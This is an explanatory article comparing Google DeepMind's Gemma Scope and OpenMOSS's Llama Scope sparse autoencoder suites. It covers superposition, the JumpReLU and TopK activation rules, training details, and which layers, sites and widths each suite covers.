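# Llama Scope and Gemma Scope: two open suites of sparse autoencoders compared

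## What are Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, and what does a sparse autoencoder do?

Llama Scope and Gemma Scope are two free suites of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that split a language model's internal activity into pieces a person may be able to interpret. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024 for its own Gemma 2 models. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope that October for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In each suite, one team trained all the SAEs with the same recipe, at many points inside a model.

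Llama Scope and Gemma Scope belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. The idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, methods that describe a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large set.

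### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (42 in Gemma 2 9B).

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, it computes a weight for each earlier token, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on each token separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

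Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Every block in a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, adds its output to a running total, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) explains in tracing such a model's computations. This running total is the residual stream. If **r** is its value for one token at the start of a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

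$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{r} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathbf{r}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad \mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{h} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}).$$

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point in the network, such as the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. Researchers can train an SAE on activations from any of these points, which they call sites. The residual stream is special because it is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, while a single attention or MLP block usually contributes a small fraction of it.

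### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A typical neuron is active for many unrelated things, so researchers could not interpret an activation in the simplest way, by finding out what each number in it stands for. Early researchers in the field had hoped to do this, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the public announcement of the suite.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than a single coordinate. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives an example with three-number activations, where the vector [1, 0, 0] means "cat". Two more concepts can have directions at right angles to that one and to each other, but a fourth must overlap with at least one of the first three. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one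 concept is present, the other also appears to be faintly present.

A purely linear network with *m* dimensions can represent at most *m* features without overlap, so the best it can do is keep the most important ones and discard the rest. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes how a nonlinear network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap and using its nonlinear step to filter out the interference.

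The filtering is feasible because any one piece of text involves few concepts. In an example from DeepMind's announcement, a question about Einstein involves relativity and an omelette recipe involves eggs, but the recipe seldom involves relativity. Two concepts that almost never occur together can share space with little interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formalizes this, distinguishing whether an activation contains a feature from whether a linear operation can extract it. In the settings it studies, where only a few features are active at a time, the number of features a model can both store and recover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

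At most 113 vectors fit into 100 dimensions at 88 to 92 degrees from one another, so a claim quoted in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), that 100,000 fit easily, is wrong. The limit follows from a standard inequality, the Welch bound. If *N* unit vectors in *d* dimensions have pairwise cosines of at most μ in size, then μ² is at least (*N* − *d*) / (*d*(*N* − 1)). Here *d* is 100 and μ is about 0.035, the cosine of 88 degrees. Many more vectors fit when there are thousands of dimensions and somewhat larger overlaps are allowed. In 4,000 dimensions, the usual estimate for random directions shows that more than a trillion can coexist with every pair between 80 and 100 degrees apart.

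It is less certain whether large language models actually use this capacity to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Templeton and colleagues first published in 2024, points to toy networks in which superposition definitely occurs. Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. *Representational Capacity* counts SAE results as direct evidence because SAEs have recovered far more interpretable features than the model has dimensions. The number of features alone is weak evidence, since whoever builds an SAE decides in advance how many directions it will have. The argument therefore depends on the features being meaningful, which has to be tested separately.

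### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and tries to recover both the set and the few directions present. The set isn't known beforehand, so the SAE learns it from unlabeled examples by representing each activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero.

It has two halves. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder takes an activation **x** with *n* entries and computes a list **f** with *M* entries, where *M* is much larger than *n*. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of **x**:

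$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The two matrices **W** and the two offset vectors **b** are what training adjusts. The function σ, the activation rule, sets most entries of **f** to zero and leaves none of them negative. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction **d**ᵢ in the model's activation space, so the second equation amounts to

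$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_M\mathbf{d}_M,$$

with only a handful of terms that are not zero. A feature is one entry of **f** together with its direction. The entry gives the strength of the feature on the current token, and a feature "fires" when its entry is above zero.

In a small invented example, activations have three numbers and the SAE has five features. Both offsets are zero, and each row of the encoder equals the matching decoder direction. The activation is **x** = (−1.12, −1.66, 3). For each feature, the encoder multiplies the direction by **x**, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score.

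| Feature (invented label) | Direction | Score | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. numbers | (1, 0, 0) | −1.12 | 0 |
| 2. French | (0, 1, 0) | −1.66 | 0 |
| 3. physics | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 4. dialogue | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 5. mathematics | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.904 | 0 |

With "physics" at 3 and "dialogue" at 2, the decoder gives 3 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (−0.6, −0.8, 0) = (−1.2, −1.6, 3). This is close to the original, with a squared error (the sum of the squared differences) of 0.01.

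In the last row of the table, "mathematics" gets a positive score only because its direction overlaps with that of "physics", an example of interference. The simplest activation rule, ReLU, sets negative scores to zero and keeps all the others, so it would have kept "mathematics" at 0.904 and raised the squared error to about 0.71. Both suites use stricter rules. Llama Scope builds on TopK, which keeps only the *K* highest scores on each token, and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which keeps only scores above a threshold. TopK with *K* = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 both produce the last column of the table.

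Real features have no labels, so researchers work out what a feature stands for by collecting passages on which it fires and looking for what they have in common. DeepMind's announcement shows a feature that seems to be related to idioms. It fires on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

The training procedure doesn't guarantee that such a feature is a concept the language model uses. It rewards the SAE for an accurate sum with few terms, and researchers hope that the best way to achieve one is to find the model's own building blocks. Lieberum and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" and reserve "feature" for the hypothetical concepts inside the language model, though earlier papers mostly use "feature" for both.

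### Width, sparsity and accuracy

Width is the number of features in an SAE, written *M* in the equations. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In the worked example, the width is 5 and two features are active on its one token.

Some of an SAE's features may be dead, meaning that they stay at zero on every token in a large sample of text. Under ReLU and similar activation functions, dead features tend to stay dead, because training adjusts a feature's weights through its effect on the reconstruction, and a feature that never fires has no effect. Dead features still use memory and computing time, and an SAE with many of them is in practice narrower than its stated width.

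Using fewer active features generally makes an SAE's reconstructions less accurate. If there were no limit on active features, an SAE could copy every activation with n coordinates perfectly using only 2*n features, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each coordinate, but the copy would be exactly as hard to interpret as the original. A single feature per token would be easy to inspect but would lose most of the activation. Training therefore aims for both a small reconstruction error and few active features, using either a penalty on activity or a fixed limit to keep the number of active features low. Because of this tradeoff, an SAE's reconstruction error means little without its L0. A wider SAE usually reconstructs better at the same L0, but it takes more compute to train and has more features to examine.

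Both teams also work with transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Researchers can replace the MLP with a transcoder and then trace a computation from a few features to a few others without having to work out what the neurons in between do.

### Who made the suites, and why

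Gemma 2 comes in sizes of about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. Llama Scope covers every layer of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both teams worked mainly with base models, which have been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions.

Both papers give the cost of training SAEs as the main reason for the release. Lieberum and colleagues contrast SAEs with cheaper interpretability techniques such as probing, which trains a simple classifier on activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output. SAEs can be very expensive and difficult to train, and a comprehensive set was out of reach for most researchers outside industry. Earlier projects on larger models had mostly covered only the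 residual stream at a single layer, and some studied proprietary models whose internals outsiders could not examine. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes the aim as "reducing the need for redundant SAE training", since other groups can use published SAEs instead of training their own.

The compute needed to train an SAE matters more because one SAE is seldom enough. Both papers aim to support circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how features at one point in a model give rise to features further on. This requires SAEs at many sites, all trained in a comparable way.

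In the announcement, DeepMind also said it hoped to make Gemma 2, its own model family, the best for open research in mechanistic interpretability.

Lieberum and colleagues posted the *Gemma Scope* paper on arXiv in August 2024 and published it that November in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Miami on analysing neural networks for language. *Llama Scope* was posted on arXiv on 27 October 2024 and appears to have remained a preprint. The news list for *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software package, includes a conference or workshop for several of the team's other papers but not for this one. Anyone can download either suite from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. DeepMind released its SAEs under a Creative Commons attribution licence, and OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope* page on Hugging Face lists the Apache 2.0 licence.

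Google DeepMind has since released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) for the Gemma 3 models, and OpenMOSS has released Llama Scope 2. The *Qwen3-1.7B* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, dates Llama Scope 2 to April 2026.

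## How does each suite decide which features are active?

An SAE's activation rule determines which of the encoder's scores, usually called pre-activations, reach the decoder. Gemma Scope keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds its feature's own threshold, which is learned along with the rest of the SAE. The OpenMOSS team trained the Llama Scope SAEs to keep exactly 50 features on each token, then replaced this fixed count with a threshold before publishing them. The released SAEs in both suites therefore use thresholds, although Gemma Scope is usually labeled "JumpReLU" and Llama Scope "TopK".

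### The trouble with ReLU and an L1 penalty

Early SAEs for language models used ReLU and relied on an L1 penalty for sparsity. This penalty is the sum of the feature values times a coefficient λ, so training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\,(f_1+f_2+\dots+f_M).$$

The penalty pushes unneeded features towards zero, but it also weakens the needed ones. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with true strength *a*, whose direction has length one. If the SAE gives the feature strength *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature by λ/2, however strong it is.

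This effect is called shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for it in trained SAEs. They froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then searched for the feature values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's values, which is consistent with shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, the best values were not higher on average.

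ReLU also handles interference badly. In the earlier worked example, an encoder offset of −1 on every feature would remove the spurious 0.904 for "mathematics", but it would also lower "physics" from 3 to 2. A threshold of 1 would also remove the 0.904 while leaving "physics" at 3. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Gemma Scope's training method, gives this as the reason both JumpReLU and TopK improve on ReLU.

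### Gemma Scope: a learned threshold for each feature

If *z*ᵢ is the pre-activation of feature *i* and θᵢ is its threshold, the rule is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i)=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training minimises the squared error plus an L0 penalty, which counts the active features and ignores how strong they are:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0 .$$

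Here ‖**f**‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in **f**, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. In the single-feature case, leaving the feature out adds *a*² to the loss as squared error, while keeping it at full strength adds λ. It is therefore best to keep the feature when *a*² is greater than λ, and to set *f* = *a*, with no shrinkage. This makes the ideal threshold √λ. The same threshold would suit every feature if their directions never overlapped, but they do, and a feature that picks up more interference needs a higher threshold. This is an argument for learning a separate threshold for each feature.

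Ordinary gradient descent can't learn the thresholds. It computes the slope (the gradient) of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves the parameter a small step downhill. But if a feature's pre-activation is 2.0, its output is 2.0 whether the threshold is 1.0 or 1.1. Moving the threshold changes nothing until it crosses 2.0, where the loss jumps. The slope is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent would leave every threshold at its starting value.

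The average loss over all tokens does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the feature off on a slightly larger share of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid z_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i),\qquad I_i=2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

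The factor *p*ᵢ(θᵢ) is the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold, which measures how often the feature is a borderline case. If a feature exactly at its threshold counts as half active, as in the paper's derivation, then *I*ᵢ is how much including the feature reduces the squared error.

If borderline uses of a feature reduce the error by more than λ on average, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold. If they reduce it by less than λ, training raises the threshold. The threshold settles where borderline uses reduce the error by exactly λ on average. In the earlier example, a threshold close to 0.904 would make "mathematics" borderline. Keeping it raises the squared error by about 0.70, so this token would push the threshold up.

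### Straight-through estimators and the bandwidth

This formula requires tokens whose pre-activation exactly equals the threshold, and a training batch almost never contains any. The method therefore uses borderline tokens, whose pre-activations fall within a window of width ε (the bandwidth) centred on the threshold.

The device for building this into training is a straight-through estimator. When the SAE computes its output, it uses the true JumpReLU with its sudden jump. When the training software then works backwards to find the slopes, it substitutes an invented slope for the missing one. For the step function that counts active features, this is −1/ε inside the window and zero outside. For JumpReLU it is −θᵢ/ε inside the window and zero outside. With these substitutes, the slope for a batch of *N* tokens comes out as

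$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\text{tokens in the window}}(I_i-\lambda).$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that this is a kernel density estimate of the true slope. Kernel density estimation is a standard statistical technique that, much like a histogram, estimates how common a value is by counting the observations near it.

Gemma Scope uses a bandwidth of 0.001 and batches of 4,096 activations, so *N*ε is about 4.1. Suppose λ is 0.005 and a feature is inside its window on two tokens of the batch, with *I*ᵢ equal to 0.010 and 0.004. The estimated slope is (0.005 − 0.001) / 4.1, or about 0.001, so the threshold goes down a little. The direction of this step depends on only two of the 4,096 tokens, and a different pair might have reversed it.

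A narrower window makes this noise worse. Lieberum and colleagues found that when the bandwidth is too small, the thresholds don't train at all and the SAEs aren't sparse. A wide window gives steadier estimates but includes tokens that aren't really borderline, and the resulting SAEs are sparse but less accurate than they could be. A bandwidth of 0.001 was a good compromise across several layers and sites. This value is meant for activations with a mean squared length of one, so the team rescaled the activations to match. Raw activations differ in length by orders of magnitude between sites, so without rescaling, a window of 0.001 would mean something different at each one. After training, the team multiplied the thresholds and offsets by the same scaling factor, so that users can feed in raw activations and the same features will be active.

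One of the method's developers suspected that a single constant bandwidth is too narrow for some features and too wide for others, in the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a post announcing the method. Separate bandwidths would need a reliable way to adapt them during training, which the developers didn't have. They had also tried to reduce noise with larger batches and momentum (averaging each step with earlier ones), but neither helped much. The shape of the window seems to matter less, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the sharp-edged window with a triangle or a bell curve.

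The L0 penalty has a gradient only with respect to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder matrices are trained only to reduce reconstruction error. Every threshold starts at 0.001, low enough to let most positive pre-activations through, and the penalty's coefficient λ rises from zero to its final value over the first 10,000 steps. After every step, the training code rescales each decoder column to length one.

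One inconvenience of this method is that nobody can choose L0 in advance. It depends on λ in a way that developers discover only by training, so the Gemma Scope team trained SAEs with a range of λ values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty that grows with the squared relative distance from a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2 .$$

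On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, training with a quadratic sparsity penalty produced SAEs close to the desired L0 at similar accuracy. Gemma Scope did not use this method, but Gemma Scope 2 uses a quadratic penalty.

### Llama Scope: the 50 largest contributions

With TopK, the developer sets L0 directly. Llama Scope starts from the recipe of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who adapted the rule from a 2013 paper on image data. The training loss is the squared error alone, with no λ to tune and no threshold to train, and the surviving features receive ordinary gradients. The OpenMOSS team set *K* to 50 for Llama Scope.

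The team made three changes to the recipe, one of them to the ranking. Plain TopK ranks features by pre-activation, while Llama Scope ranks them by

$$z_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert ,$$

the pre-activation times the length of the feature's decoder column. An active feature adds *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ to the reconstruction, and the length of that vector is exactly this product. The rule therefore keeps the 50 features that would add the longest vectors. The product serves only for the ranking, and the decoder still receives the unmultiplied value.

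Llama Scope ranks features by the product of pre-activation and decoder column length because it lets those lengths vary. Suppose training doubles one column and halves the matching encoder row and offset. When active, the feature contributes the same amount to the reconstruction as before, and the product is unchanged. But its pre-activation is half as large, so plain TopK may drop it in favour of a less important feature. Gemma Scope avoids this problem by fixing every column's length at one, which makes the pre-activation equal to the product.

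The team also lowered *K* gradually, a schedule called K-annealing. *K* began at 4,096, the number of entries in a Llama-3.1-8B activation, and fell to 50 over the first 10% of training. A large *K* lets many more features fire, and so learn, early on. If *K* were 50 from the start, a feature that began with low scores might never be among the top 50 on any token. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially detects the direction it writes, and added a second loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error. With both changes, 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead.

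Gemma Scope also starts with a weak sparsity penalty and strengthens it by gradually increasing λ. This phase is much shorter than Llama Scope's, lasting 10,000 steps, or about half a percent of a training run of 8 billion tokens.

Finally, after training, the team replaced the count with a single threshold on the products, chosen so that 50 features are active per token on average. This makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE, so the number of active features can differ between tokens.

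### One token under four rules

A made-up SAE with four features shows how much the rule can matter. On one token, its pre-activations are 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and its decoder columns have lengths 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 1.0.

| Feature | Pre-activation | Decoder length | Product | Plain TopK, *K* = 2 | Llama Scope's ranking, *K* = 2 | Common threshold of 1.4 on products | Separate thresholds on pre-activations |
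|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | kept | dropped | kept | kept (threshold 2.5) |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | kept | kept | kept | dropped (2.5) |
| C | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | dropped | kept | kept | kept (1.0) |
| D | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | dropped | dropped | dropped | kept (0.1) |

Plain TopK keeps A and B. Llama Scope's ranking drops A, which has the highest pre-activation but a short decoder column, and keeps C, whose contribution is the longest of the four. The common threshold keeps A, B and C, one more than *K*. The separate thresholds keep A, C and D. D passes because its threshold is only 0.1, while B is five times as strong but falls below its own threshold.

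A second token shows how the conversion sets its threshold. If its pre-activations are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the products are 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.2, and only C is active at a threshold of 1.4. The first token has three active features and the second has one, so the average is two, which is the *K* used to train the SAE. Any threshold from 0.9 up to just below 1.5 would give the same result on these two tokens, but with millions of tokens the range is very narrow.

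Dividing the common threshold by a feature's decoder length gives that feature's threshold on the pre-activation. In the example, 1.4 becomes 2.8 for A, 1.4 for B, 0.7 for C and 1.4 for D, and the same three features are active. So a converted Llama Scope SAE has a separate pre-activation threshold for each feature, but the common threshold and the decoder lengths determine them all. In Gemma Scope, each threshold can vary independently.

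### Evidence for Llama Scope's changes

The OpenMOSS team tested the changes by training or running SAEs with one ingredient altered. Converting a trained SAE from TopK to a threshold made almost no difference to its performance. This agrees with an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who replaced TopK with a fixed threshold in finished SAEs and varied the threshold. The threshold did as well as TopK at the same L0 when it left fewer features active on average than in training, but worse when it left more active. Llama Scope's conversion aims for the same average as in training, which is at the edge of the range where a threshold matches TopK. Gao and colleagues could extend that range by training with two values of *K* at once, which slightly reduced accuracy at the original *K*.

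K-annealing made training converge faster but ended at the same loss. This saves compute, which is useful when training 256 SAEs, but there is no sign in this result that it makes the SAEs more accurate.

The ablation of the decoder lengths is the hardest to interpret because the team suspects a bug in the baseline, and there are good reasons to agree. The baseline, whose decoder columns had fixed length, lost at least 0.05 of explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that a reconstruction captures. Taken at face value, that loss would make free lengths a large improvement.

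Any SAE with free column lengths and Llama Scope's ranking has an exact equivalent with columns of length one. Dividing each column by its length and multiplying the matching encoder row and offset by the same number leaves every product and every reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the lengths therefore doesn't limit what the SAE can express, and a real gap would have to come from the course of training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues held the columns at length one in their main JumpReLU experiments, but later removed the constraint and found that accuracy at a given L0 didn't change. They hadn't fully explored the consequences, and JumpReLU isn't TopK, but they reported nothing like a loss of 0.05. The case for ranking by the product rests on the argument that lengths are arbitrary, which is sound for any SAE whose columns can vary in length, and the ablation adds little to it.

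### What still differs in the released SAEs

The published files confirm that Llama Scope's released SAEs no longer use TopK. GitCode (2024), a code-hosting site that mirrors the Hugging Face release, has the configuration of an SAE for the residual stream after layer 7. This configuration sets the activation function to "jumprelu", with a single threshold of about 0.169 for all 131,072 features, and enables a setting that includes the decoder lengths in the rule. Neuronpedia's *4-llamascope-res-32k* page also lists the architecture of a narrower SAE, at layer 4, as "jumprelu".

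Both suites use a threshold, so whether a feature is active depends only on its own pre-activation. Under TopK, a feature whose pre-activation hasn't changed can become inactive because another feature has grown stronger, which makes it harder to trace cause and effect between features. A threshold also avoids the computation needed to find the top *K* among tens of thousands of scores.

Gemma Scope learned a separate threshold for every feature, while each Llama Scope SAE has one threshold for all its features. Separate thresholds may not improve accuracy much. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) tested a rule with a common cut-off. For a batch of *B* tokens, it keeps the *K* × *B* highest pre-activations in the whole batch, so some tokens can use more features if others use fewer. In the two-token example, with the products as scores, this rule would keep the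 four values 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5, the same features as the threshold of 1.4. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations about as well as JumpReLU, despite having no separate thresholds.

The same experiments point to a weakness in how Llama Scope's SAEs were trained. BatchTopK consistently beat TopK at the same average L0, so letting the number of active features vary during training helps. Gao and colleagues had already called the fixed count "likely suboptimal" and said that the constraint should ideally apply to the average. Llama Scope's training used exactly 50 features for every token, simple or complicated, and its conversion lets that number vary only after the features have been learned. Training by count and running with a threshold is still current practice, but newer work tends to apply the count across the batch instead of to each token. *Persistent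 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains and then switches to a fixed threshold estimated from the training statistics.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU makes only a modest difference to accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with 131,072 features trained on 8 billion tokens at three sites in each of three layers. JumpReLU was at least as accurate as TopK at the same L0 and often slightly better. They called JumpReLU SAEs "a mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because they are more efficient to train. The researchers invented JumpReLU SAEs and tested them on their own company's model, and they invite others to repeat the comparison on other model families. Features in a sparse code should fire rarely, but both rules produced a few that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, though these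 were fewer than 0.06% of the total.

The training methods affect users mostly in how they change the sparsity. Gemma Scope users pick another SAE for the same site, trained with a different λ. In Llama Scope, they can raise the common threshold, which should work about as well as choosing a smaller *K* for the same SAE, based on Gao and colleagues' results. Lowering the threshold to get many more than 50 active features is riskier, since the SAE was not trained to combine that many.

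## What does each suite cover, and what did it take to train?

Llama Scope has SAEs and transcoders at two widths for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope covers three sizes of Gemma 2, but has transcoders only for the smallest. Its SAEs have up to about a million features and come in several sparsity levels at each location in the model. To train Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 22 million gigabytes. The OpenMOSS team generated the activations for Llama Scope during training.

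### Models, layers and widths

In this table, versions of an SAE that differ only in sparsity count as one. Both teams number layers from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth.

| Suite and model | Layers | Sites | Widths | Sparsity levels | SAEs | Features (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B base | all 32 | residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoder | 32,768 and 131,072 | one (L0 about 50) | 256 | 21.0 |
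| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B base | all 26 | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,384 and 65,536 | several | 156 | 6.4 |
| | all 26 | transcoder | 16,384 | several | 26 | 0.4 |
| | 12 | residual stream | 32,768; 131,072; 262,144; 524,288 | several | 4 | 1.0 |
| | 5, 12, 19 | residual stream | 1,048,576 | several | 3 | 3.1 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B base | all 42 | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,384 and 131,072 | several | 252 | 18.6 |
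| | 20 | residual stream | 32,768; 65,536; 262,144; 524,288 | several | 4 | 0.9 |
| | 9, 20, 31 | residual stream | 1,048,576 | several | 3 | 3.1 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B instruction-tuned | 9, 20, 31 | residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 | several | 6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 27B base | 10, 22, 34 | residual stream | 131,072 | several | 3 | 0.4 |

Llama Scope contains 256 SAEs, with two widths at each of four sites in each of 32 layers. Half have 32,768 features and half have 131,072, for a total of about 21 million. The 256 include 64 transcoders, which OpenMOSS counts as SAEs.

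Gemma Scope's main grid has 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 SAEs on the 2B model and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 on the 9B, for a total of 408. None of these are transcoders, so the comparable Llama Scope count is 192, which excludes its transcoders. Gemma Scope's main grid has 25 million features. Lieberum and colleagues give a total of more than 30 million, which is right if it includes the 8.1 million features in the extra residual-stream SAEs on the two smaller models. Everything in the table adds up to 34.4 million. DeepMind released over 2,000 sets of weights, so the 457 Gemma Scope entries average more than four sparsity levels each.

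These totals are a poor measure of how many different concepts the suites contain. The residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so SAEs on neighbouring layers can learn the same feature. SAEs of different widths at the same site can too. Lieberum and colleagues expect many of their features to overlap.

According to a comparison on OpenMOSS's model card for *Llama Scope*, the largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 34 million features, all at one layer in the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, while Gemma Scope spreads about as many over more than 200 points in its models. Gemma Scope is therefore better suited to following a computation through a model, but at any one point it probably misses rare concepts that a much wider SAE would find.

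### Where Gemma Scope is fuller

Gemma Scope's choice of sparsity levels is its most useful addition for everyday work. Lieberum and colleagues note on the suite's landing page that the SAE in Neuronpedia's demo has a file path ending in "layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71". Other L0 values are available for the same layer and width. Llama Scope offers no choice of sparsity level, so a name such as "L15R-8x" specifies only the layer, the site and the width (8 times the 4,096 entries of an activation). A researcher using Gemma Scope can check whether a finding holds at several sparsity levels, while a Llama Scope user can only adjust the threshold.

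Gemma Scope also includes residual-stream SAEs of six widths, doubling from 16,384 to 524,288, after layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B, with matching sparsity coefficients. DeepMind trained these to study feature splitting, in which one feature in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specialised features in a wider one. Splitting uses the extra width without covering many new concepts. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may encourage it, because one feature for a frequent combination of concepts can replace several separate features.

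The SAEs with about a million features are not part of this series of widths because DeepMind trained them with a different range of sparsity coefficients. Comparing them with the narrower SAEs would mix the effect of width with the effect of the penalty. Llama Scope has only two widths to compare at each site, 32,768 and 131,072 features, but it has both on every layer. Gemma Scope's main grid also has two widths throughout, which differ by a factor of four on the 2B model and eight on the 9B.

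For the 27B model, Gemma Scope has SAEs at only three points, all in the residual stream, about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Researchers can use them to see which features are present there, but they would need SAEs or transcoders at the points in between to find out which attention layers or MLPs produced a feature.

The SAEs for the instruction-tuned 9B model are at similar depths. DeepMind trained them on the same kind of pretraining documents as the other SAEs, not on conversations, but put the marker for a user's message before each document and the marker for the model's response after it. The model therefore processed each document as if a user had sent it. The SAEs learned from the document and the response marker, but never from an actual response. DeepMind excluded the opening user marker from the SAEs' training because its activations are unusually large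 and it is the same for every document.

Llama Scope has no SAEs trained on an instruction-tuned model. OpenMOSS later released a separate set for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B. The set appears on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* page.

The comparison table on the *Llama Scope* model card omits Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 27B. It also lists the same four sites, "R, A, M, TC", for both suites and lists both as covering every layer. Gemma Scope has no transcoders for the 9B model, but a reader could easily conclude from the table that it has them at every layer.

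### Where Llama Scope is fuller

Transcoders are Llama Scope's clearest advantage in coverage. It has 64, at two widths for every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, with 5.2 million features in total. Gemma Scope has 26, all at one width, with about 426,000 features in total, on a model with roughly a third as many parameters. Researchers can therefore use Llama Scope's transcoders to trace computations through every MLP of a mid-sized model, which they can't do with those in the first Gemma Scope.

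Gemma Scope's transcoders also require some care in loading. Before each MLP, Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. DeepMind moved these gains into the MLP's weights before training the transcoders. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but the transcoders were trained on inputs without the gains, so if someone passes in the ordinary normalised activations, every entry has the wrong scale. Lieberum and colleagues publish the loading code that makes the adjustment.

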